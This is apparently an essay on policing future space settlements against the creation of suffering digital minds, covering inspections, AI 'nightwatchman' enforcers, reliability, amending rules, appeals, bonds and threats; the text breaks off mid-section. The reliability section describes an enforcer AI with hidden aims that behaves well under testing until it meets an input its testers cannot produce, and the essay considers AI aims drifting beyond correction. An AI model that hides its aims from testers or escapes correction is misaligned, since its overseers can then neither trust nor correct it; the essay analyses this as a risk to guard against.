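Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only states can request a challenge inspection, so someone who lives beside a secret chemical plant has to hope that a foreign government will request one. The minds most at risk in a simulation have no government except the one that may be hurting them. The grant should therefore let any inhabitant call an inspector without the owner finding out.

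Even a channel that few victims could use might help. Suppose a tenth of the million victims manage to call, and one in 10 million of the other programs makes a false or mistaken complaint. That gives 100,000 genuine calls and about 100,000 false ones, so about half the calls would be genuine, compared with one in a thousand of the test's alarms.

A lack of complaints from inhabitants would prove very little about how they are treated, since owners can design minds that never complain. Some victims also wouldn't know whom to call. A villager in a simulated plague, for example, has never heard of inspectors and might pray for help instead. Builders could tell inhabitants where they are and how to get help, but that would ruin many historical simulations. Where inhabitants aren't told, an independent guardian should follow their lives and call inspectors on their behalf.

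Inhabitants should also have some right to keep inspectors out. They could refuse to let anyone read their thoughts in detail, but they couldn't block the one-word test, because otherwise an owner would build minds that always blocked it.

The right to call would also need protection against rewinding. *Secure homes for digital people* explains that an attacker could save a copy of a digital person and run it again with a billion different inputs until it responded as the attacker wanted. An owner could do the same to a mind that had tried to call for help, restoring it to the moment before the call and changing the conversation until it stayed silent. The essay suggests a tamper-resistant chip that numbers and signs every input, so that the person's program rejects any input with the wrong number. Distant settlers might eventually defeat the chip, like any other secure hardware. The inspector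 who answers the call has to live nearby, since a distant victim's message could take millions of years to reach Earth.

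## Placing an enforcer in every settlement and keeping its rules correctable

A nearby inspector could answer a victim's call quickly, but an owner with more machines and better weapons could ignore the inspector. Grantors who want violations stopped immediately need a *local enforcer*, an AI system inside each settlement with the power to detect and stop forbidden acts there.

### The nightwatchman proposal

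Forethought published the most developed plan for such an enforcer in August 2026, in *A nightwatchman on every probe*. The name comes from the "nightwatchman state", another term for Nozick's minimal state. Forethought's version would protect property, like the one in *AI 2040*, and would also stop anyone from destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. It would work like this:

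1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent nightwatchman. People settle its design and rules beforehand, even if that delays departure.
2. In the colony, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else. It watches industrial growth and permits new superintelligent AI only if that AI shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
3. The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusts, audits how settlers use computers and other resources, and stops prohibited acts.
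4. No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman on board.
5. Legitimate authorities can update the rules, for example after a vote.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between distant traders who asked it to, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. Slow probes without self-replicating machines could travel without one. But a nightwatchman must be aboard the first probe that could win a race for territory, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower an enforcer that came later.

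This plan would remove the delay that makes enforcement from Earth fail, but grantors would still have to change its code. The code covers only astronomical suffering, so a nightwatchman that followed it literally would ignore a hell with a hundred victims.

### Drawbacks that a ban on suffering makes worse

Forethought's main worry is *lock-in*, a state in which rules or values become so stable that later generations cannot change them. A code that is too broad or too hard to amend could end moral progress, but people will find ways around a code that is too narrow and rewrite one that is too easy to amend. Forethought also warns that a fault shared by all the enforcers would endanger every colony at once. Some people would also value the future less because of the surveillance, which might have to cover every large industrial facility.

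Forethought has two suggestions for limiting the surveillance, but neither would help much with suffering. It hopes the nightwatchman will need to watch only large-scale industry, since superweapons and fast probes probably require it. But to find small hells, the nightwatchman would have to check every computer that could hold a mind.

The other suggestion is to switch the nightwatchmen off once settlers have reached every available star and the galaxies have drifted out of contact, because a disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest. Most lives might come after that point, so only a small fraction would be lived under surveillance. But Forethought acknowledges that switching off would leave suffering unprevented. A community could wait until then to create the extreme suffering it had been barred from creating. An enforcer that upholds a conduct condition must therefore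 stay on permanently, and most of the people who ever live might live under it.

Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It does not trust any present government with such power, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. But it expects engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precise remits.

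Such a guarantee would be much easier to give for a rule about probes than for one about extreme suffering. Engineers can define a probe, so they might prove that the enforcer stops only probes that lack a copy of it. What counts as extreme suffering is a matter of judgement. If the engineers replace that judgement with a fixed list of indicators, they can prove that the enforcer follows the list, but not that the list is right. If they let the enforcer judge for itself, they can prove much less about what it will stop. Forethought's condition is therefore hardest to meet for stopping extreme suffering, the task that conditional shares require.

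### How reliable the enforcers must be

Forethought asks for "100% reliability", which a footnote in the essay relaxes to an expected number of failures well below one across all civilisations and the whole future. Suppose there are 100 billion settlements, each with one enforcer, and the grantors accept a 1 per cent chance that at least one enforcer ever fails. If each fails independently with a very small probability *p*, that chance is about 10<sup>11</sup> × *p*. So *p* can be no more than about 0.01/10<sup>11</sup>, or 10<sup>−13</sup>, which is one chance in 10 trillion over an enforcer's whole life. If an enforcer serves for a trillion years, the limit is about 10<sup>−25</sup> a year.

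Nobody could confirm such a figure by testing. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so confirming a rate of 10<sup>−13</sup> would take about 30 trillion flawless trials. Each trial would have to cover a settlement's entire history, including clever people's attempts to defeat the enforcer. Sufficiently detailed simulations might contain minds that suffer. An enforcer with hidden aims could also behave well until it received something its testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of a number too large for them to factor.

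Designers would have to rely on mathematical proof and on tools for reading the enforcer's internal workings. But a proof applies only if its assumptions are true, and a one in a million chance that the designers had assumed something false would be 10 million times the permitted risk.

Most grantors don't need a standard nearly this strict to prevent suffering. In the earlier model, even grantors who set harm at 1,000 could tolerate leakage of 0.2 per cent. If enforcers failed in one settlement in a million, the resulting leakage would be at most one part in a million. The limit of 10<sup>−13</sup> is for catastrophes that spread, and for people who think a single hell would outweigh everything else. A worse possibility is that an enforcer misuses its power and no colony can overthrow it. The model does not count that danger, so a low leakage figure alone doesn't show that the enforcers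 are safe.

### Identical enforcers or varied ones

The calculation assumes that enforcers fail independently, but copies of one design will have the same faults. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault that eventually disables every enforcer built to it, and that the designs fail independently and cover equal numbers of settlements:

| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is faulty | Chance that all are faulty | Expected share of settlements affected |
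|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1 in 10<sup>200</sup> | 1% |

Forethought describes this as a trade-off between diversity and security. If one rogue settlement could destroy all the others, the grantors should use a single enforcer design, because each new design is another chance of disaster. But the suffering that a conduct condition is meant to prevent mostly stays where it is created, so extra designs leave the expected harm unchanged and almost eliminate the risk of losing every settlement at once. They also give a community that discovers a fault less reason to tell the others how to exploit it.

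Grantors could put three enforcers of different designs in the same settlement and require two of them to agree. The system would then fail only if at least two were faulty, which has a probability of about 0.03 per cent if faults are independent. In practice the risk would be higher. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. And if the grantors' definition of suffering leaves out some kind of mind, all three enforcers will overlook it.

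*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an earlier proposal for a superintelligent peacekeeper on Earth, suggests dividing the work instead. One system would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within its powers, and a third would act. If the United States and China couldn't trust a single system, each could build one to oversee the other. But the proposal doesn't settle what would happen if the two disagreed, for example over an invasion of Taiwan. If enforcers in a distant settlement deadlocked, the victims there would get no help from them.

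### Keeping a rule intact for a trillion years

An enforcer also has to retain its purpose over time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could preserve detailed goals without losing any information, and build institutions that pursue those goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

One proposal is to store goals in minds, because a text records too little. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma raised by new technology. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders and then answer questions on their behalf indefinitely.

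An enforcer can store its rules very securely by keeping digital copies. Suppose it keeps three, and each has an independent one in a million chance of being corrupted in any period. At the end of each period, it compares the copies and restores any that differs from the other two. The rules are lost only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same period. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of this is about 3 × (10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, per period.

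If the period is a year, about three such failures would be likely over a trillion years, which is too many. But each additional pair of copies greatly reduces the risk. With nine copies, five must fail together, and the probability falls to about 1.3 × 10<sup>−28</sup> a year. Across 100 billion settlements and a trillion years, the chance of a single failure is then about one in 80,000.

The copies must fail independently, but a single meteor could destroy them all if they were in one building. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore store them far apart, so that only a settlement-wide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Redundancy also protects calculations, if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer.

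### Why the meaning is harder to keep than the text

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program that runs correctly can still change as it learns, and an enforcer has to learn about its settlement to police it. In people, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and factual beliefs. If the same is true of an AI, learning new facts could change its values. The enforcer's rules also refer to concepts, such as "mind" and "person", whose meanings may shift as it learns.

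Suppose that after a million years, settlers routinely merge their minds and separate again. A thousand of them merge, and each brings a mild pain of −10. The enforcer must decide whether this counts as a thousand mild pains or one terrible one, and even a perfect copy of the founders' rule would not contain the answer.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping an untouched copy of the original judge and starting it whenever a difficult case arises. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, and treating their word as final. But to rule on mind-merging, the judge must first learn about it, and its values could change while it learns. The institution could therefore start several copies, explain the facts to each in a different order, and see whether they agree. It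 could also give a less informed copy an accurate summary of the verdict and ask whether the better informed copies had broken a rule it never wanted broken.

These checks can't always distinguish corruption from progress. A judge from 1700 who heard an accurate summary of modern views on women, slavery or animals might be certain that something had gone wrong with his successors. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as changes nobody wants. An institution determined to prevent drift could forbid philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. This would also stop anyone from discovering that the enforcer had been ignoring a whole class of victims.

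The paper therefore expresses more confidence in preserving data than in preventing drift. It also raises the concern that its own safeguards, which involve repeatedly restarting and testing an AI, might mistreat a being that matters morally. Grantors who forbid suffering minds should make sure that the AI enforcing the ban in each settlement doesn't suffer.

### Amending the rules across light years

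Since the founders will probably make mistakes, somebody should be able to correct the rules. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, could change. Forethought likewise imagines that everyone could vote for a new prohibition, which every nightwatchman would then adopt.

Such a vote would be very slow. A proposal from Earth would take 50,000 years to reach a settlement 50,000 light years away. The ballots would take as long to come back, and the result as long to go out, so the new rule would take effect there 150,000 years after someone proposed it. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. For very distant settlements, the expansion of the universe would eventually make voting impossible. Some might still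 receive amendments for a while, and would have to obey rules they could not vote on.

Forethought doesn't expect many updates, because scientists will probably have worked out which disasters are physically possible before anyone leaves. This is more plausible for physical disasters than for suffering, because settlers may keep inventing new kinds of mind long after they lose contact with Earth.

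Letting each settlement amend its own rules would solve the problem of distance, but a community that wanted a hell could then vote to legalise one. Grantors could allow local votes to protect more kinds of mind but not fewer. A local majority could still abuse that power by declaring a minority's way of life a form of suffering and having the enforcer stop it. It would be safer to let local scientists propose changes to the tests for suffering and have the original judges accept only those the evidence supported.

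Any vote also needs a definition of a voter. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* pointed out that people could break a resource allocation scheme by cloning themselves or producing loyal offspring very quickly. The same tactic would win elections. The essay's writer suggested treating all clones of a person as one entity. That would deal with exact copies but could deny separate votes to clones who had lived apart for centuries.

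*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would require a consensus of the world's major powers to amend or retire its peacekeeper. It would not name those powers, because a country that matters now may have few inhabitants later. Consensus becomes very difficult as the number of parties grows. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a good amendment, all of them will agree about 35 per cent of the time when there are ten parties, and less than once in 30,000 attempts when there are a hundred.

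### Letting powers expire

Grantors who doubt that anyone will manage to repeal bad rules could make rules expire unless people renew them. Forethought recommends this for major new laws and institutions, with a term of perhaps 20 years. It cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should expire after 19 years. It also gives the example of Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which made countries other than the United States more willing to join. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later.

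Unlike Intelsat's members, settlers beyond the reach of signals could not meet again and bargain, so a lapsed rule would stay lapsed unless they chose to restore it themselves. If the ban on suffering minds were set to expire, a community that disliked it would only have to wait for it to lapse.

It makes more sense to let the enforcer's powers expire than to let the ban on tormenting people expire. For example, the grant could allow the enforcer to restrict large private computers for 20 years at a time, and only if a local tribunal found that no narrower measure would protect victims. The restriction would end unless the tribunal renewed it, but the ban would remain.

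Forethought also suggests measuring the term by the amount of computing done instead of by the calendar. This would suit digital settlers, for whom 20 calendar years might feel like 20,000. But a community could end the term early by running pointless calculations, so the term should be measured only by the time that minds experience, if an enforcer can measure it.

### Appeals against a wrongful finding

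An enforcer that mistakes joy for agony could shut down a happy world. That world's owner could not wait 100,000 years for an appeal to reach Earth and an answer to return, so the court has to be local too. None of the proposals describes such a court in detail. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* comes closest, with a panel of humans, AI systems, or humans with AI advisers that would settle ambiguities in the rules. Alternatively, the AI could predict what a named panel would agree to, or what a fair bargain between the powers would be. Such a prediction is a poor basis for an appeal because the AI under challenge would be making it.

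Appeal judges should differ from the enforcer in design and training, because restarting the enforcer's original judge would catch errors the enforcer had picked up since its founding, but not errors it had from the start. The judges would also need the power to make the enforcer obey. If the enforcer keeps a decisive advantage over everyone in the colony, it will comply only if its designers built it to, and they would have to prove that they had.

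While an appeal is under way, the enforcer should do whatever is easiest to undo. For a simulation, this usually means pausing it, which stops any agony immediately, although people outside may miss a friend or lose money. If the owner wins, the enforcer should restart the simulation and pay compensation. The enforcer should not delete minds or confiscate territory until the appeal is over. Biological settlers can't be paused, so for them the enforcer might remove the source of the pain and leave everything else alone.

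Victims the enforcer ignores need a way to appeal even more than owners do. The guardians who follow the lives of simulated people could appeal for them.

### People who never accepted the terms

The founders of a settlement may have agreed to the enforcer, but their descendants will not have. Jefferson thought that enforcing a law on a later generation was "an act of force and not of right". Madison replied that the living also benefit from what the dead built, and that people who leave a law in place can be taken to accept it. The descendants inherit a galaxy along with the condition, so they have received something in exchange. But if an unbeatable machine enforces the condition, leaving it in place is weak evidence that they accept it.

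Asking each generation to agree to the enforcer would also prove little. Forethought expects that people will be able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, perhaps including their biological children, so a community could design its descendants to welcome or hate the enforcer.

Founders might also bind their descendants far more tightly than any grantor would. In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter asked what would stop believers from telling an AI to keep them faithful forever, and expected the practice to spread as people competed to show their devotion. Another doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few hundred years, but suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. An enforcer could apply that rule, which might leave later generations freer than they would be without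 an enforcer. But it would then have much broader powers than the narrow code Forethought has in mind would give it.

The ban on creating suffering minds has a stronger claim to bind later generations than most inherited rules. Jefferson objected to the dead ruling the living, but a mind in a simulated hell is also one of the living, and it never accepted its owner's terms. If descendants could ignore the ban, they could impose a far worse fate on the next generation than the founders had imposed on them. This argument justifies little beyond a ban on torment. It would not justify an inherited tax, or a permanent limit on computers that harmed nobody.

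### Whether a community under guard still governs itself

A community with a nightwatchman could choose its own religion, economy and laws, and might go for centuries without noticing any interference. Followers of the philosopher Philip Pettit would still say it wasn't free, because he holds that people lack freedom when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The nightwatchman would decide which AI systems the settlers could build and, if the settlers were digital, how intelligent their children could become.

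The settlers would also lose the option of revolt. In the discussion under *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, one commenter noted that war is the last resort behind today's negotiations between states, so if an AI bans war, much depends on what replaces it. Without war or a substitute for it, a community would have little leverage to negotiate better terms. The proposal would have the AI keep improving so that it could safely permit more capable systems. But each improvement could cause its aims to drift, and the settlers could do nothing about it.

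Pettit's objection is weaker if the enforcer's power is not arbitrary, which is why it matters so much to guarantee that its code is narrow. A machine that can only stop torment is more like a fixed barrier than a master, but it becomes much more like a master if it has to judge what counts as torment, searches every computer for it, and allows no appeals.

Forethought replies that the alternatives would lock in more of the future. A wave of probes that turned everything into pleasure would end diversity, and an immensely wise AI that made every important decision would end freedom. Forethought's nightwatchman leaves most choices to the settlers, so it may be close to the least lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe.

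Sending settlers out with no enforcer also makes some outcomes permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* counts it as a lock-in event if independent groups scatter in different directions and can never coordinate again. If defenders have the advantage in space, the first owners of each star could keep it indefinitely, whatever they did there, and their victims would be trapped with them.

*Celestial Anarchy*, a paper on the Outer Space Treaty, argues that private enforcement can sustain property rights in space without a sovereign, as it has at times on Earth. If so, an enforcer could leave property, contracts and taxes to the settlers. It would still have to protect suffering minds itself, because those minds own nothing and cannot hire anyone to protect them.

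LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a historical reason to rely on institutions that can adjust. The liberal institutions that helped produce industrial growth also steered the early industrial countries away from the worst outcomes, although Marx, who foresaw falling wages and concentrated power, had concluded that only a radical transition would be enough. Workers took part in that correction by voting, organising and going on strike. A community's own institutions might correct its treatment of members in the same way, but they are unlikely to help minds that the community created in order to hurt them.

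Forethought's comparison leaves out the option of staying in the solar system for longer, which would lock in almost nothing and, by Ord's estimate, lose very little. Grantors who cannot yet prove that an enforcer would stay within its code could use the extra time to work on a proof. They would need some authority to stop early departures, but it could operate within the solar system, where people can vote on its rules and hear the result the same day.

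## Using bonds and staged grants to secure compliance

A community that stood to lose something by cheating would need less enforcement. Grantors can arrange this with a *bond*, something of value that the community deposits and loses if it breaks the condition. They can also use a *staged grant*, a share handed over in instalments, with each new one dependent on the community's conduct under the last.

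### How large the deposit must be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect it to benefit them more than any other use of the same time and resources. In his model, offenders keep their gains whether or not they are caught, but are punished only if they are caught. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example that a one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as much as a certain fine of $100.

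Let *g* be what a community gains from a violation, *q* the chance that someone detects and punishes it, *B* the bond, and *F* the value of the instalments still to come. A community that cheats gains *g* and loses *q*(*B* + *F*) on average, so it complies if

*q*(*B* + *F*) ≥ *g*

If the gain from a breach, *g*, is 10, the bond and the remaining instalments must together be worth 20 when the chance of detection is one half, and 200 when it is one in 20.

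Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied similar reasoning to police and other officials who might take bribes. Their formula, as set out in Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017), is slightly more lenient because officials who are caught lose the bribe as well as the job. If *q* is the chance of being caught, the job has to be worth only (1 − *q*)/*q* times the bribe more than their next best option. For a bribe of 10, that is 10 when the chance is one half and 190 when it is one in 20. Grantors should use the stricter formula, because a community that wants its victims to suffer already has what it wanted by the time anyone finds them.

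A delayed loss also deters less. If the community discounts the future at a rate *r* and forfeits its deposit *T* years after the violation, the deposit must be e<sup>*rT*</sup> times as large. At 1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay raises the required 20 to about 22, but a thousand-year delay raises it to about 440,000. So for a distant settlement, someone nearby has to hold the deposit.

Because inspections are expensive and deposits are not, the formula seems to favour inspecting very rarely and demanding an enormous bond. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) shows that the simplest theory recommends the same to employers, but they do the opposite. About 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and hardly any employer asked new staff for a deposit.

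Dickens and colleagues consider several explanations for why employers don't rely on large bonds to deter misconduct. Workers have little cash, though employers could at least take what they have. Employers might invent breaches to keep the money. Courts refuse to enforce penalties far above the loss that a breach causes. Dickens and colleagues find a fourth explanation most convincing, that harsh penalties offend the honest majority, who then work less willingly. Grantors can solve the cash problem by holding back part of the share, but this could still cause resentment among people who never meant to break the rule.

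Becker gives another reason to spend money on detection. The evidence he cites on serious crime in the United States suggests that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which is how people behave if they like taking risks. If a community behaves the same way, doubling *q* will deter it more than doubling *B*.

However, inspecting more often may not raise *q* by much. In an Indonesian experiment that Olken describes, the government raised the chance of an audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent for some villages that were building roads. Missing spending on the main items fell from about 28 per cent to 19 per cent. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly lost receipts and skipped procedures, which seldom prove theft. Project leaders in the audited villages also gave more of the paid work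 to their relatives. Similarly, an inspector who visits every settlement could find many faults in the paperwork without proving that any mind had suffered.

### When the deposit is worth little to its owner

A deposit of territory is worth only what the community could lawfully do with it. If a community's retained value is 5 per cent, then land that would have been worth 100 to it without the rule is worth 5 with it, and losing that land costs the community 5. The required deposit is therefore 20 times as large as for a community that loses nothing by obeying. The table uses the invented retained values given earlier and a gain of 10 in every case:

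| Community | Retained value | Deposit needed at *q* = 0.5 | Deposit needed at *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves punishment to God | 100% | 20 | 200 |
| Wants wild animals on other planets, accepts substitutes | 44% | 45 | 455 |
| Wants to punish sinners itself, rejects substitutes | 10% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wants the past to exist again exactly, rejects substitutes | 5% | 400 | 4,000 |

Bonds therefore work worst on the communities that grantors fear most. The first community in the table wouldn't build a hell anyway.

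The share may be worth too little to the community to serve as the deposit. Suppose a share would be worth 1 to a community without the rule and *R* with it. The community gains 1 − *R* by breaking the rule everywhere and can lose at most *R*. Even if detection is certain, the threat of losing the whole share deters it only if *R* is at least one half. If the rule leaves a community only 5 per cent of the share's value, it would readily give up lawful use of the territory to use it once without restriction.

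A smaller penalty can deter a violation that is caught early. If enforcers always stop a violation before the community has obtained about 5 per cent of the possible gain, losing a share worth 0.05 is enough. A bond can therefore support a fast local enforcer, but it is a poor replacement for one.

Medieval rulers made a similar mistake about the value of hostages. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England agreed to a truce with John Marshal and took John's son William as security. John used the truce to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated what William was worth to his father. He also couldn't bring himself to carry out the threat, and William survived.

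Grantors may fail in both ways, by assuming that everyone wants a galaxy as much as they do and by being unwilling to evict a billion people from one. To find a better deposit, they could return to the list of aims they used to estimate retained value and choose something lawful that the community cares about deeply. For example, people who want to punish sinners may also love their cathedrals, but threatening the cathedrals would mainly hurt worshippers who have harmed nobody.

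### Handing over the share in steps

One reader of Forethought's nightwatchman proposal suggested giving people their resources gradually instead of handing everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe at once. The grantors would multiply each party's resources by ten, watch what happened, and multiply them again. The reader counted about seven more steps before people received their full portion of a Dyson swarm, a set of structures that collect the Sun's energy. All of this would happen before anyone left for the stars, while inspectors were still close by.

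In the early steps, a community has far more to gain by obeying than by cheating. Suppose its resources would be worth 1 to it without the rule, and it expects seven more tenfold increases. If it cheats now, it gains less than 1. If it waits, its resources will be worth 10 million, and even at a retained value of 5 per cent, using them lawfully is worth 500,000. Almost any chance of detection would therefore deter it.

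The last step removes this protection, because once the community has received everything, *F* is zero and only the bond is left. Tenfold steps make this worse than equal steps would, since the final instalment is nine-tenths of the whole. A community that has always meant to build a hell therefore has an incentive to behave perfectly until that instalment arrives, because it can then build a much larger one.

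There is some evidence that the prospect of future gains restrains people now. Olken reports research by Niehaus and Sukhtankar on an Indian jobs programme in which officials put invented workers on the payroll. When this fraud became more profitable on projects that paid by the day, officials stole less on projects that paid by the piece, apparently because they didn't want to risk losing a post that would soon be worth more to them. This supports the theory behind staged grants, although the officials' future gains came from more theft.

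How much the grantors learn from good conduct depends on how well a community can hide its intentions. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a community intends to build a hell. If a community with that intention were impulsive and had an even chance of revealing it at each step, seven steps of good conduct would reduce the grantors' estimate to below 0.1 per cent. If it were patient and had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it at each step, the estimate would fall to about 9.4 per cent. Staged grants are much better at revealing carelessness than patiently hidden intentions. A community whose weather models contain minds would probably discover this while its computers were still small, and the reader who suggested staged grants mainly wanted to find such failures before distance made them hard to correct.

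Grantors could avoid a last instalment by continuing the payments indefinitely. For example, they could put a tenth of the territory in a local trust that paid the community an income for as long as it kept to the conditions. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless income of 1 a year is worth 100 today, and it will still be worth 100 in a million years. The community would never fully own its share, which some of its members would resent. If its gain from cheating grew with its computing power, the income would also have to grow to keep deterring it.

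### Members who did nothing wrong

Becker points out that most punishments hurt people other than the offender. Forfeiting a galaxy would be an extreme case, since the people who lost their homes would include children, those who had opposed the violation, and perhaps the rescued victims.

A shared deposit also gives members good reason to watch their neighbours before a violation but to keep quiet after one, because anyone who reports a hidden hell may cause their own family to lose its home. Grantors could let members who report a violation keep, or even enlarge, their part of the share.

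Taking the whole deposit at the first offence also leaves nothing to deter further or worse ones, a problem Stigler noticed in criminal law. If the penalty for stealing $10 is death, the thief might as well steal $10,000. Similarly, a community that had already lost its whole deposit over one tormented mind would have no reason to stop at one. Dickens and colleagues suggest making the fraction forfeited depend on the seriousness of the offence. A community with a deposit of 200 might lose 20 for a small violation and still have 180 at stake.

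### Grantors who invent a breach

Whoever holds a valuable deposit is tempted to keep it. Becker and Stigler suggested that officials should buy their jobs, but Olken points out that if the entry fee is high, the state gains by dismissing people without cause. Grantors who wanted a galaxy back could likewise falsely claim that its owners had broken the rule.

False accusations also weaken the deterrent. Let *e* be the chance that an obedient community loses its deposit anyway. Cheating raises the risk only from *e* to *q*, so the condition becomes (*q* − *e*)(*B* + *F*) ≥ *g*. With *g* at 10 and *q* at 0.5, the required deposit rises from 20 to 25 if *e* is 0.1, and to 100 if *e* is 0.4. No deposit is large enough if the grantors are as likely to punish an obedient community as one that cheats.

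Whoever holds a deposit may be tempted to keep it. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983), an article on hostages in business contracts, illustrates this danger with a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. He does better to offer the ugly one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. The best deposit is something its owner treasures but its holder has no use for. A community's own archives or sacred places would therefore make better deposits than an empty galaxy that the grantors would like to settle.

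Holding a deposit gives a party power over the depositor even if it can't keep the money. Baseball teams give players' fines to charity, but Dickens and colleagues ask whether a reader would trust them with $10,000 of the reader's money that they could only give away, since they could threaten to do so unless the reader did them a favour. Grantors could similarly demand votes or trade concessions from a community by threatening to report a violation. An independent tribunal should therefore decide whether a breach has occurred. The grantors could also post their own bond, which would go to the community if the tribunal found that they had made an accusation in bad faith.

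### Coal mines and Hungary

American coal companies have posted bonds since Congress passed a law in 1977 requiring them to restore the land they strip. The regulator may return up to 60 per cent once a company has refilled and reshaped the pit, but keeps the rest until plants have grown back and survived for years. The bonds are often too small. Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, estimated in 2021 that the remaining restoration in seven eastern states would cost between $7.5 billion and $9.8 billion, while the bonds came to about $3.8 billion.

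Some states also let large companies promise to pay for the work without depositing anything. Three of the biggest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. The companies later replaced most of the promises with better security, but such a promise is worth least when the company is failing, which is when the regulator is most likely to need the money. A settlement that pledged its future output as a bond would be making the same kind of promise.

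The European Union has tried withholding instalments. In December 2022 its member states suspended €6.3 billion of development funds for Hungary, 55 per cent of the funding for three programmes, because of corruption risks in public spending. The European Commission was also withholding larger sums until Hungary made its courts more independent. Hungary passed a judicial reform in May 2023, and that December the Commission released up to €10.2 billion. Hungary did not complete other reforms the EU had asked for, and at the end of 2024 it permanently lost about €1 billion.

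The money evidently secured some compliance, even from a government reluctant to give up control over courts and contracts. But the Commission released the €10.2 billion one day before a summit at which Hungary could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine, and the European Parliament sued the Commission over the decision. A community that has something the grantors need could bargain for its deposit in the same way. The measures also stopped new EU research and exchange grants to about 20 Hungarian universities, whose students had no say in how the government awarded contracts.

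### Bonds and payments to refrain

A bond returns to the community something it already owns, or would have owned under the ordinary terms of the grant, whereas a payment to refrain gives it something extra. The two look the same in the deterrence condition because *F* has the same effect whatever its source.

The difference between a bond and a reward appears when a community is strongly tempted to break the conditions. Suppose two communities are each due a share of 100, and the second wants the forbidden act ten times as much as the first. If grantors hold back 10 from the first and 90 from the second, they are using a bond, since both communities end up with 100 if they obey. If they instead promise the second community an extra 500, they are rewarding it for having worse desires. Becker and Stigler had a similar concern about raising officials' pay to deter bribery, and proposed selling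 the jobs so that officials would not profit overall. A bond no longer works when even the whole share is too small a deposit to secure compliance. Grantors then have to rely on enforcement, exclude the community or pay it.

### Threats

A community may also demand payment to refrain from something it doesn't want to do. In Forethought's example, Bob cares greatly about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources for a purpose he thinks worthless. Whether or not he pays, Bob would prefer that Alice had never existed, whereas an ordinary trade leaves both sides glad they met. Forethought adds that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

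A conduct condition could treat making a threat as a breach, so that a community that makes one loses its next instalment. This works only if the grantors refuse to give in, so they could leave the decision to a tribunal with no power to make concessions. Forethought doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. There is little public research on threats, partly because writing about the subject may encourage people to make them.

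Tobias Baumann of the Center on Long-Term Risk has suggested deflecting threats with a *surrogate goal*. The grantors would build their AI negotiators to object to something harmless, such as anyone making a metal sphere of a certain size, as strongly as they object to suffering. An extortionist who only wanted payment could then threaten to make spheres, and nobody would suffer if the talks failed. But the surrogate goal would not deflect threats from a community that wanted a hell for its own sake.

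### Bargaining from a lottery

People whose cruel wishes are sincere can gain as much as extortionists if a negotiation has the wrong baseline, meaning the outcome expected if talks fail. Thomas Cederborg found this problem in a version of *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In this version, a delegate for each person negotiates over what the AI will do. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would choose one of them to decide everything if they failed to agree, which philosophers call a *random-dictator* baseline.

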